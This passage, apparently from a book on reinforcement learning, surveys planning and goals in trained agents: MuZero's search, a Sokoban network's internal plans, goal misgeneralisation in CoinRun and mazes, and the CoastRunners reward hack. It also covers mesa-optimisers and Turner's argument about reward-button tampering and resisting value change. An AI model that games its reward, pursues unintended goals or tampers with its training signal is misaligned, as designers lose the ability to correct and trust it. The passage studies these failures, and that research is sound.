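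If the engineers switched off the search in the lever example, the policy network would still go left, because it learned to match searches that went left. Much of what looks like planning in a trained MuZero may be behavior that the policy network learned from earlier searches.

### Searching for overestimates

A search picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose ten actions are each worth 0.5, but their estimates range from 0.3 to 0.7. The search picks the action estimated at 0.7 and gets 0.5. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model" for this reason. Averaging within the tree can cancel errors, but choosing the maximum favours overestimates.

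In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added a search three steps deep to MR.Q, a program that learns a model but doesn't search with it, and tested the result on simulated robots. The average score fell from 1.46 to 0.67 on one set of tasks and from 0.84 to 0.65 on another, but rose from 0.31 to 0.38 on humanoid robots with hands. Inaccuracy in the model didn't cause the drops, since the model was about as accurate as that of TD-MPC2, a similar program that usually scored higher with search than without it.

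The trouble was that the search chose the program's actions during training, but the value function's targets assumed the actions of a separate policy network. The program rarely tried the policy network's actions, so experience didn't correct their estimated values, which drifted upwards. Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate, which raised the three scores to 1.54, 0.81 and 0.58.

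Another remedy is to search less. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) adds a tree search to Q-learning but keeps it shallow so that the model's errors don't build up.

### Reward, predicted reward and the designers' purpose

These results support the claim that MuZero's search pursues predicted reward, because the search follows the prediction when it differs from the actual reward. But this doesn't mean that MuZero tries to make its predictions high. Suppose the hall had a third door, leading to a machine that would rewrite the network to predict a reward of 100 for everything. The search would evaluate that door with the present network. If the present network predicted no reward behind it, the program would avoid the door, whatever the rewritten network would predict.

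A woman who walks to a shop that has closed down wants groceries and falsely believes the shop is open. We can tell that groceries are her goal because she turns back when she sees the shutters. The frozen MuZero never turns back. Its behaviour in the hall fits a desire for reward combined with a false belief about the lever, but it fits a desire to pull the lever equally well. An engineer can edit AlphaZero's scoring rule without changing its estimates, but in MuZero the single prediction that pulling the lever gives a reward of 1 serves as both the belief and the desire.

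With learning switched on, a system that wants reward should stop pulling the lever once doing so no longer brings reward, while a system that wants to pull the lever should continue. The Mountain Car experiment favours the first description, since MuZero did change its destination, though slowly. So there is a good case that MuZero together with its learning algorithm pursues reward, but a much weaker case that the frozen program does.

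MuZero and a searcher with a perfect copy of the reward rule both pursue what the designers wanted only through the reward. Suppose the designers rewarded pulls of a lever because the lever pumped water into a tank. If the pipe breaks and the rewards continue, both systems will keep pulling, whether or not MuZero is still learning. Someone has to notice the empty tank and change the reward. In chess, the reward for winning is so close to what the designers want that the difference rarely matters.

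## A Sokoban player that plans without a built-in planner

AlphaZero and MuZero use search that people programmed, and Leela's policy network learned from games played using search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network that had no built-in search and no examples of search to learn from. It learned the puzzle game Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning and behaved as though it planned. Other researchers have since found plans inside networks of the same design.

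### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid with walls and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The levels here have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Unless that corner is a target, the player can no longer finish the level. Other bad pushes are harder to spot, such as one that blocks the only corridor to another box. The player receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, -1 for pushing one off, and -0.01 for every step.

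Guez and colleagues call the network DRC, for "Deep Repeated ConvLSTM". It has three layers, and each layer keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next. A layer updates each square's numbers by combining them with those of the neighbouring squares. In the version that later researchers studied most, the network runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The ticks give the network time to work on a position, but the design doesn't specify how to use that time.

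After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. Guez and colleagues tested for planning by behaviour alone, reasoning that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think. A network trained on four boxes lost only 3.5% of its performance with seven. When they made it stand still for a few steps at the start of harder levels, its success rate rose by about 5%.

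### Three conditions for planning

Behaviour like this could have other causes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for planning inside a DRC they had trained, which solved 97.3% of new levels. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they say a policy plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence what it does. The policy doesn't need a separate model of its environment, as long as it predicts consequences somehow.

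Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plans square by square. They labeled each square with the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either label can be "never". They could fill in the labels only after the network had played the level to the end.

They then trained probes to read each label from the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. As a baseline, they gave the same kind of probe only the visible contents of the square. The score, called macro F1, gives the five possible labels equal weight and has a maximum of 1. A probe that always answered "never" would score just under 0.2. Averaging the published scores for the five labels gives these results:

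| What the probe predicts | Baseline | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's future moves | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Future pushes of boxes | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

When the probes could also read the eight surrounding squares, the baseline scores rose to 0.46 and 0.52, but the best score for pushes rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. The network evidently stores each part of a plan at the square where it applies. Bush and colleagues also tested whether it stores its next ten moves in order. Probes for these moves did only slightly better than the baseline, even with access to a whole layer, which suggests that the plan is organized by square rather than by the order of moves.

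### Routes that grow and change

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board as the network ran. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once, until they met. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it suits Sokoban because both ends of each route are visible from the start.

Some of the routes changed before the player acted on them. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to a nearby target. That push would have blocked the corridor and kept the player from getting behind the box to push it further or reach another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, two boxes started with routes to the same target, and then one box's route changed to lead to a different target.

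The researchers also changed levels during play. When they put a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network switched to the shortcut in three of the five published examples and kept its old route in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them.

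These revisions are the main evidence for the second condition, but they are weaker evidence than the probe results. They are selected examples from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see. An unworkable route would disappear if the network evaluated it, but it might also disappear for another reason.

### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

To test the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels that the network could solve by a short way or a long way. The choice was between paths for the player in half the levels and between routes for a box in the other half. Without intervention, the network took the short way. The researchers then edited its numbers while it played, using patterns that the probes had learned to recognise. They added the pattern for "never" along the short way and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long way.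 An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar size.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, learned patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
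| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The arrows clearly affect what the network does. But the researchers added the "never" patterns at every step, and the interventions worked less often without them, especially for the player's path. So part of the effect came from blocking the alternative.

In another set of 200 levels, the network could push a box onto a nearby target, but doing so blocked a corridor that it needed later. The network solved none of these levels unaided. Adding an arrow for the player's later step into the corridor let it solve levels that it had failed.

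Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test, using another DRC on difficult standard levels. Editing the arrow for a box changed the network's action as intended in 49% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when they counted success in any one of the three alternative directions as enough, provided that the push didn't leave the box obviously stuck. When they imposed a poor plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

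### Time to think

Extra time improves the plans. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more ticks, the decoded arrows became better predictions of what the player later did. In levels with a corridor that the player could block by mistake, longer corridors required more time. The network solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor without extra steps, but it needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor. This is to be expected if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

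The researchers also examined the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. It began to benefit from extra thinking time in the same period that its arrows became easy to decode. General improvement could explain both changes, so this evidence supports the other results but is weak on its own.

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found that in ordinary play the network sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level. The accuracy of its plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles and by 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. Forcing the network to wait six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. Each step reduces the network's reward, so training probably preserved the habit because the better plans gained more reward than the extra steps lost.

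### How a route extends and retreats

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a DRC trained for two billion steps. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square. They found that 59 of the 96 channels represent paths, often in a single direction. In a "push right" channel, a high number at a square means a box there will go right. When they cut off these channels' memory of earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

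In a simplified example, a box is in column 1 of a row and a target is in column 5. The network first marks column 1 as "push right" because a box is there, and column 4 because the target is next to it. Its weights then copy the mark forward from column 1 to column 2, and backward from column 4 to column 3. Columns 1 to 4 are now all marked, which gives a complete plan of four pushes. Other weights let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

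If a wall blocks the route, the network puts a negative number there. The same weights that extend a route then carry the negative number back along it and erase the last few steps, so another route can grow. Where two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the strongest wins.

To test the erasing mechanism, the researchers changed the negative number at a wall to a positive one. In one level, the network then planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change prevented the erasure 85% of the time in channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in channels for the next few moves.

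This supplies some of what the selected examples lacked. A blocked route disappears because the weights encode that a box can't enter a wall, which is a simple prediction about consequences. But the account doesn't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers found the same main structures in four more DRCs that they trained separately.

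### Planning or learned heuristics

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, describe model-free systems in the more usual way, as reacting to their current situation "without anticipatory modelling". If this were true of DRC, it would have learned many rules about which way to push in different arrangements of walls. A probe could still read the arrows, but they would be a by-product that played no part in choosing moves.

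Editing the arrows changes the moves, which is good evidence against the by-product explanation. It is less useful against a subtler explanation, that the network has a real plan but improves it by rules of thumb, without comparing the outcomes of alternatives. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues favoured this explanation, with low confidence. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones that needed more work from A*, a standard search algorithm. Their later study did find competing routes, but the route with the strongest activations in the network wins, and it need not have the best outcome.

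The network uses heuristics such as "go straight unless blocked" to build a route many moves long and repair it before the player sets out, rather than having a ready-made reaction to each position. Chess networks have so far provided clear evidence only of looking ahead. The Sokoban network's rules also work on much larger boards. In the later study, it solved a maze-like level on a 40-by-40 board after its output stage was replaced and some of its weights were multiplied by 1.2.

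DRC's design helps with this, because the network applies the same weights at every square and its layers have the shape of the board, so it is unclear how often other networks would learn to plan. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of similar plans in a ResNet, a common type of network that carries nothing over between moves, but that network was also playing Sokoban.

### A goal that someone could replace

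DRC meets the planning half of Turner's internal-planning criterion better than any other network discussed so far that has no built-in search. The other half requires the network to represent a goal. Bush and colleagues infer that DRC tests routes by whether they connect a box to a target. It even formed such routes on boards with no player, where it could not carry out any plan, although it sometimes dropped them later.

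The network may represent connecting boxes to targets as a goal, or this may just describe what its procedure does. One way to find out would be to replace the goal and leave the planning intact, as an engineer can do by editing AlphaZero's scoring rule. For example, an engineer could try to make DRC plan to line the boxes up along the left wall. This would require changing which squares the backward routes start from. Adding a false target to the network's numbers wouldn't be enough, because the network would then have the old goal and a mistaken belief about where the targets are. These studies didn't include this test, although researchers have redirected a maze-solving network by editing its numbers.

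The closest attempt, by Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024, had little success. They trained a probe to predict which target would next receive a box, but it scored only 0.54, and using it to edit the network changed the action as intended in 4.6% of cases. A different probe might do better, but there is so far more evidence of a procedure specialised to boxes and targets than of a goal that the procedure uses.

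The rules of the game are also built into the procedure. If boxes started to slide until they hit something, the frozen network would presumably keep planning one-square pushes, because its weights extend routes that way. Under the causal definition, it would then not be an agent, even though it can plan around a new wall. On Butlin's instrumental view, it is one because it learned from the results of its own moves.

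The 2025 study goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Taufeeque and colleagues add that its values differ from the reward. Their version of the game subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each step, but the numbers in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. To show this, they wrote two unfinished routes for one box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of completion. The network finished both and kept the longer one, although its six extra pushes would reduce the reward by 0.6. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

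In normal play, the network usually chooses short routes because they connect first, so it saves steps without representing the reward's penalty for each step. The experiment shows that the network leaves this penalty out when it compares routes. It is weaker evidence that the network has a different goal, because someone who wants to get home quickly may also take the first road that comes to mind.

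## Policies that pursue something other than the reward

The Sokoban network ignored the penalty for each step when it compared routes, but it still finished almost every level. Other policies have kept their skills but used them to reach places where there was no reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced such policies by training them with the reward in one place and then moving it.

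### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, using PPO, an actor-critic method that builds on REINFORCE. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the policy still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

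Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that coincided with the reward only during training. A policy that dies or gets stuck in a new situation shows a failure of capability instead. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a competent policy can use its skills to reach states that an incompetent one would never reach.

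In the training levels, a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end earn the same 10 points, so the reward can't favour either. Which one the network learns then depends on which is easier to learn, and going right doesn't require recognising a coin.

When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the policy went for the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a policy trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

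The original policy may not have been completely indifferent to coins, since it missed them somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see them would. But *CoinRun* (2023) points out that such a small advantage could come just from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in mazes. They trained a policy to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese anywhere within a small region near the corner during training helped only partly. The policy kept relying on location, even though it had become an unreliable guide, until the region was quite large.

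In another maze, the rewarded object was a yellow diagonal line. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the policy chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fitted "yellow things" and "diagonal lines" equally well, so whether this is a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

In the last experiment, opening a chest earned reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test reversed this ratio, making half the keys useless, but the policy still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it already had.

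### A boat that never finished

A policy can also do what the reward favours without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress round it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

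| | Boat race | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | Finish the race | Get the coin |
| What earned reward | Hitting targets | Getting the coin |
| What the policy did | Circled in a lagoon | Ran to the end of the level |
| Reward it earned by doing so | High | Low |

The two failures need different remedies. A better scoring rule might have fixed the boat's behavior, while more varied races with the same rule would probably just have made the boat better at collecting points. CoinRun's scoring rule was already right, and more varied levels fixed the policy's behavior.

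According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Skalse and colleagues call a stand-in for the true reward "hackable" if it ranks some policy above another that is better by the true reward. The boat's score, for example, ranked circling above finishing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how small the error in a reward can be. In their example, a system waits in an ordinary state, passes through a preparatory state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of 20 and returns to waiting. If the wait lasts 100 steps on average, a full round averages 102 steps and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

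Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the preparatory state a reward of 1, because it is a useful step towards the goal. Under this reward, a full round earns 21 in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, but staying in the preparatory state earns 1 per step. The best policy under the mistaken reward therefore stays there forever, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

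Here the designers rewarded a means as if it were an end. In the game with keys and chests, the designers rewarded only opening chests, but the policy still learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to that end.

The boat's circling doesn't show that its policy pursued reward as such, because a policy that aimed to hit those three targets would have circled just like one that aimed to get points. If the targets in the lagoon had stopped giving points, the frozen policy might well have kept circling, and the program would then have had both failures at once.

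### Trained for one thing, searching for another

The standard vocabulary for these gaps comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes what people or algorithms have optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises, if it optimises anything. For example, a designer optimised the shape of a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't optimise anything.

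Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well by an objective represented inside it. A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for good parameters. They call its objective the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. If the trained network is also an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is Greek for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that performed well, rather than one that somebody wrote down.

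For example, suppose that every door in the training mazes is red and that reaching a door earns reward. In these mazes, a network that searches for routes to red things earns as much reward as one that searches for routes to doors. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first network will go to a red object and the second to a door.

The outer alignment problem is making the base objective match what the designers want, and the inner alignment problem is making the mesa-objective match the base objective. The boat is a failure of outer alignment. CoinRun looks like a failure of inner alignment, but strictly it is one only if the network searches for ways to reach the end of the level. Nobody has shown that it does, and Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

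Hubinger and colleagues use a weaker term, "behavioural objective", for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve. A policy that runs right and jumps over obstacles purely out of habit could have "reach the right-hand end" as its behavioural objective. Testing a policy on a level where the only route to the end first leads a long way left would help show whether it is following such a habit or searching for a route.

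### Inside the maze network

Finding out what such a policy represents requires looking inside it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained. The network has about 3.5 million parameters, and during training the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right.

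When the cheese was not in the corner, this network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at a fork. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, so cheese that was near but hard to reach still attracted the network. The researchers conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the situation affects which one it follows.

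About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To check whether these channels affected the network's moves, Mini and colleagues replaced their contents with those from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

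They then changed just one of 32,768 numbers, setting one position in one channel to 5.5. This often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the usual path to the top right corner and failed for some others. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's location.

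Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, but the edit may only give the network a false belief about where the cheese is, as with a false target in Sokoban. Their other edits are ambiguous in the same way. They computed the difference between the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in one without. When they subtracted this difference, the network went for the cheese less often, and in many cases it behaved as though it couldn't see any. If the difference represented how much the network wanted cheese, one might expect adding it to make the network go for the cheese more often, but it didn't.

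Adding a similar edit for the corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't have the opposite effect. These edits therefore give some control over where the network goes, but they don't isolate a goal that can be strengthened or weakened.

The maze network has an identifiable representation of the thing it often heads for, but nobody has shown that it plans a route. The evidence from Sokoban is nearly the reverse on the two halves of Turner's internal-planning criterion, because that network makes plans but researchers haven't found a separate goal in it.

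### "Reward is not the optimization target"

The dispute over whether AlphaZero optimises its reward grew out of an essay by Turner, who also supervised the maze study. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, if a trainer pressed a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, a reward optimizer that could reach the button would press it and leave the rubbish on the floor.

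Turner claims that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. For example, a robot might be trained to handle rubbish, with a button that causes the training updates when pressed. Early in training, the robot responds to rubbish because that is what it sees and handles, so the updates strengthen those responses. It may later learn that the button causes the updates. But its training has never strengthened a decision made in order to cause an update, so this knowledge gives it no motive to press the button.

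The other claim is that reward serves to change the network, as the REINFORCE update shows, and does not express how good an outcome is. This is true whatever the policy ends up pursuing. The claim about what systems will value is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. That scope includes the CoinRun policy but not programs like AlphaZero, whose search scores finished games directly.

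One objection is that some algorithms have been proven to eventually learn the policy with the highest return, wherever the reward may be. Turner replies that these proofs assume the learner explores everything. If they applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. A real system doesn't try every action and may never press the button.

A stronger objection is that training selects for reward, since the surviving policies are the ones that earned a lot of it. Turner agrees, but replies that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that wants it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, a robot that wants rubbish in the bin will do as well as one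 that wants reward.

CoinRun supports this answer, because the training selected for coins and produced a policy that ran to the end of the level. But the answer depends on the coin always being at the end. With random coins in 2% of the levels, reaching the end no longer always earned the reward, and selection began to favour the coin. In the boat race, finishing and scoring diverged during training, and the policy learned to score. The selection argument therefore becomes stronger as training includes more situations in which reward is separated from the things that usually accompany it. If the robot could sometimes reach the button during training, pressing it would earn reward and the updates would strengthen pressing. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button out of reach until the system can foresee what pressing it would do.

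At that point, Turner expects a system that cares about rubbish not to press the button, because pressing it would make the system stop caring about rubbish. This assumes the system can predict changes to its own values and plan to avoid them. Nothing in the CoinRun experiments comes close to that ability.

Other critics think the argument fails for the most capable systems. People often do things because they expect them to be rewarding, and Turner allows that some people care about reward itself. A system that predicted reward more accurately and chose more consistently might act for reward more often than people do. This objection mostly concerns systems that plan with a model, which Turner's note excludes. But a policy trained by a model-free method, which the note does cover, might also learn to adjust its behaviour to the rewards it observes, and it would then be an exception to the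 argument.

The dispute affects what designers need to do. If capable systems pursue reward, designers have to protect the reward from tampering and make sure it has no loopholes. If the systems pursue whatever coincided with reward in training, designers need to know what that was. CoinRun is relevant to the second possibility but doesn't test the first, because the policy never had a way to get the points without the coin.

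### Behaviour that fits many goals

Finding out what a policy pursues is harder than watching what it does. Abel and colleagues point out that, according to research on inferring rewards from behaviour, a reward of 0 for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy equally good.

One way to exclude the zero reward is to test how well a goal predicts the policy's choices, as MacDermott and colleagues do when they measure goal-directedness. The zero reward predicts no better than a coin toss, so it gives any sequence of ten choices between two actions a probability of 1 in 1,024. A goal that gives a 90% probability to each action the policy took gives the whole sequence a probability of about 35%.

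Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation by comparing how probable a policy's path is if the policy pursues some goal with how probable it is if the policy is a "device", a fixed set of reactions to whatever is in front of it. A policy misgeneralises if the goal explanation makes its path more probable and its reward is low. They tested this on artificial paths in a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position got a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route got about 7%. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

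Several goals can each predict a policy's behavior well. The CoinRun policy's goal might be to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To test which, Langosco and colleagues let the player pass through the wall. The policy kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

The critic that had helped to train the policy gave its highest estimates when the player was next to the wall, and the coin had no noticeable effect on them. These estimates differed from both the designers' goal, which was to get the coin, and the actor's behaviour, which was to go right. In the earlier example of a mouse on ice, the actor followed its critic because it only had to pick the larger of two numbers. The actor here was a network that had learned its own approximation of what the critic rated highly in training.

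Each test of this kind can distinguish between some candidate goals but not others. For example, "go right" and "get away from the starting point" would both take the player through the wall. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may result in goal misgeneralisation.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a network's goal can be read from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is a good reason not to expect one pattern that marks a goal in every network. It applies less to studies like the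 maze network one, in which researchers looked at a single network's activity and tested what happened when they changed it.

### Training that looks for the difference

The CoinRun experiments suggest that adding training levels where the intended goal and its rivals require different behavior could help. But designers may not know what the rival goals are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that finds such levels automatically.

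Suppose a mouse gets a return of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner gets an average return of 0.99, just short of the maximum of 1. Real training stops when the policy is nearly optimal, so if a return within 0.01 of the maximum is close enough, training may stop with a mouse that ignores cheese.

Regret is the difference between what a policy earns in a level and what the best policy would earn there. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in most levels and 1 in the few where the cheese is away from the corner. An adversary that chooses the levels with the most regret will choose only those, which raises the mouse's average regret from 0.01 to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.01 of the lowest possible regret against such an adversary is also within 0.01 of the best return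 on any mix of the available levels.

Existing methods only approximate this adversary. In experiments with a maze like this one, ordinary training succeeded only when about 10% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The most advanced version, which was given the exact best possible score, succeeded in all three test games even when only 1 level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

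In practice, a program has to estimate the best score from its own past attempts. In a game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training, apparently because its attempts at levels with few chests had rarely scored well. None of the methods can select a revealing level if none exists, although one method succeeded when it could create such levels by editing others.

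To fix CoinRun's failure, the method also needs the reward to be correct in the unusual levels it finds. If the reward has a loophole there, training will teach the policy to use it, as happened with the boat.

In *CoinRun*, a program trained on the standard levels keeps learning in the new ones without receiving any reward information there, and it reportedly generalises to the coin. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) replaces the network with a decision tree, a list of yes-or-no tests that people can read. In a small grid with the goal always in the same corner, the tree showed that the policy relied on fixed positions, and training with random positions corrected this. The original policy got stuck when the positions changed, which looks more like a failure of capability than pursuit of another goal under the definition in Langosco and colleagues.

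### Predicting and reading goals

Another approach is to predict what a policy will pursue from its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 policies to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two targets in succession. They then offered each policy 276 different pairs of objects. The policies mostly had consistent preferences among these objects, though nothing in training had required them. Object scores based on some of a policy's choices correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

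The policies usually favoured shape over colour, whereas the policy that encountered the yellow gem had favoured colour. So there seems to be no general rule about which feature a policy will favour, even among similar networks in mazes. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each feature has a value and an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the target's features until its score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4, all values start at 0 and the values of the target's features rise equally fast.

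| | Red | Cross | Diamond | Score of red cross | Score of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After further training on a red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

In the second stage, the red diamond already scores 2 because it is red, so its shape gains little value. The policy comes to prefer the red cross, even though its latest training rewarded only the diamond. In the model, when the cross scores 1 point higher, the policy chooses it about 73% of the time.

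The full model, which allows some features to be learned faster than others, predicted the policies' choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. Brown and Young used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and it is unclear whether more complex goals would add up feature by feature.

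Researchers have also begun to locate goals in models that control robots. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) studies OpenVLA, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot arm's movements. OpenVLA learned from demonstrations, not from reward. In a simulated kitchen with ten tasks, it completed 78% of the tasks it was told to do. When the instruction forbade a task, as in "do not put the bowl on the stove", it did the forbidden task 79% of the time.

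Srivastava and Aqlan redirected the robot by changing the network's activations for the words of the instruction. At layer 8, a fixed change made it carry out a different task in 12 of 18 trials. Between layers 12 and 20, fixed changes and one-time replacements failed in all 158 trials. The information had spread by then, so the researchers had to replace the activations again for every part of each movement, which worked in 15 of 18 trials at layer 24. These edits come closer to replacing a goal than the ones in the maze network, because they changed the task while every object stayed where it was, though one could still say that the robot had misread its instruction.

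They also tested whether a probe that reads the goal could warn of misbehavior. For forbidden tasks it was useless, since it raised the alarm in every trial, including the 25 in which the robot did nothing wrong. It did better when the instruction changed partway through a task. The robot followed the new instruction only 35% of the time. In 88% of comparisons between trials with the same pair of tasks, the probe gave a higher warning score to the trial where the robot ignored the change than to the one where it complied. A probe that used only the image and the instruction scored 87%, so this kind of monitoring may not require access to the network's internals.

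## A robot hand that adapts after training

Most of the frozen policies in the earlier cases kept doing what had worked in training, even when their actions no longer had the same effects. The policy controlling a robot hand that OpenAI demonstrated in 2019 was also frozen, but when the researchers changed the physics of its simulated world, the hand slowed down for a while and then recovered.

### Varied simulations and a memory

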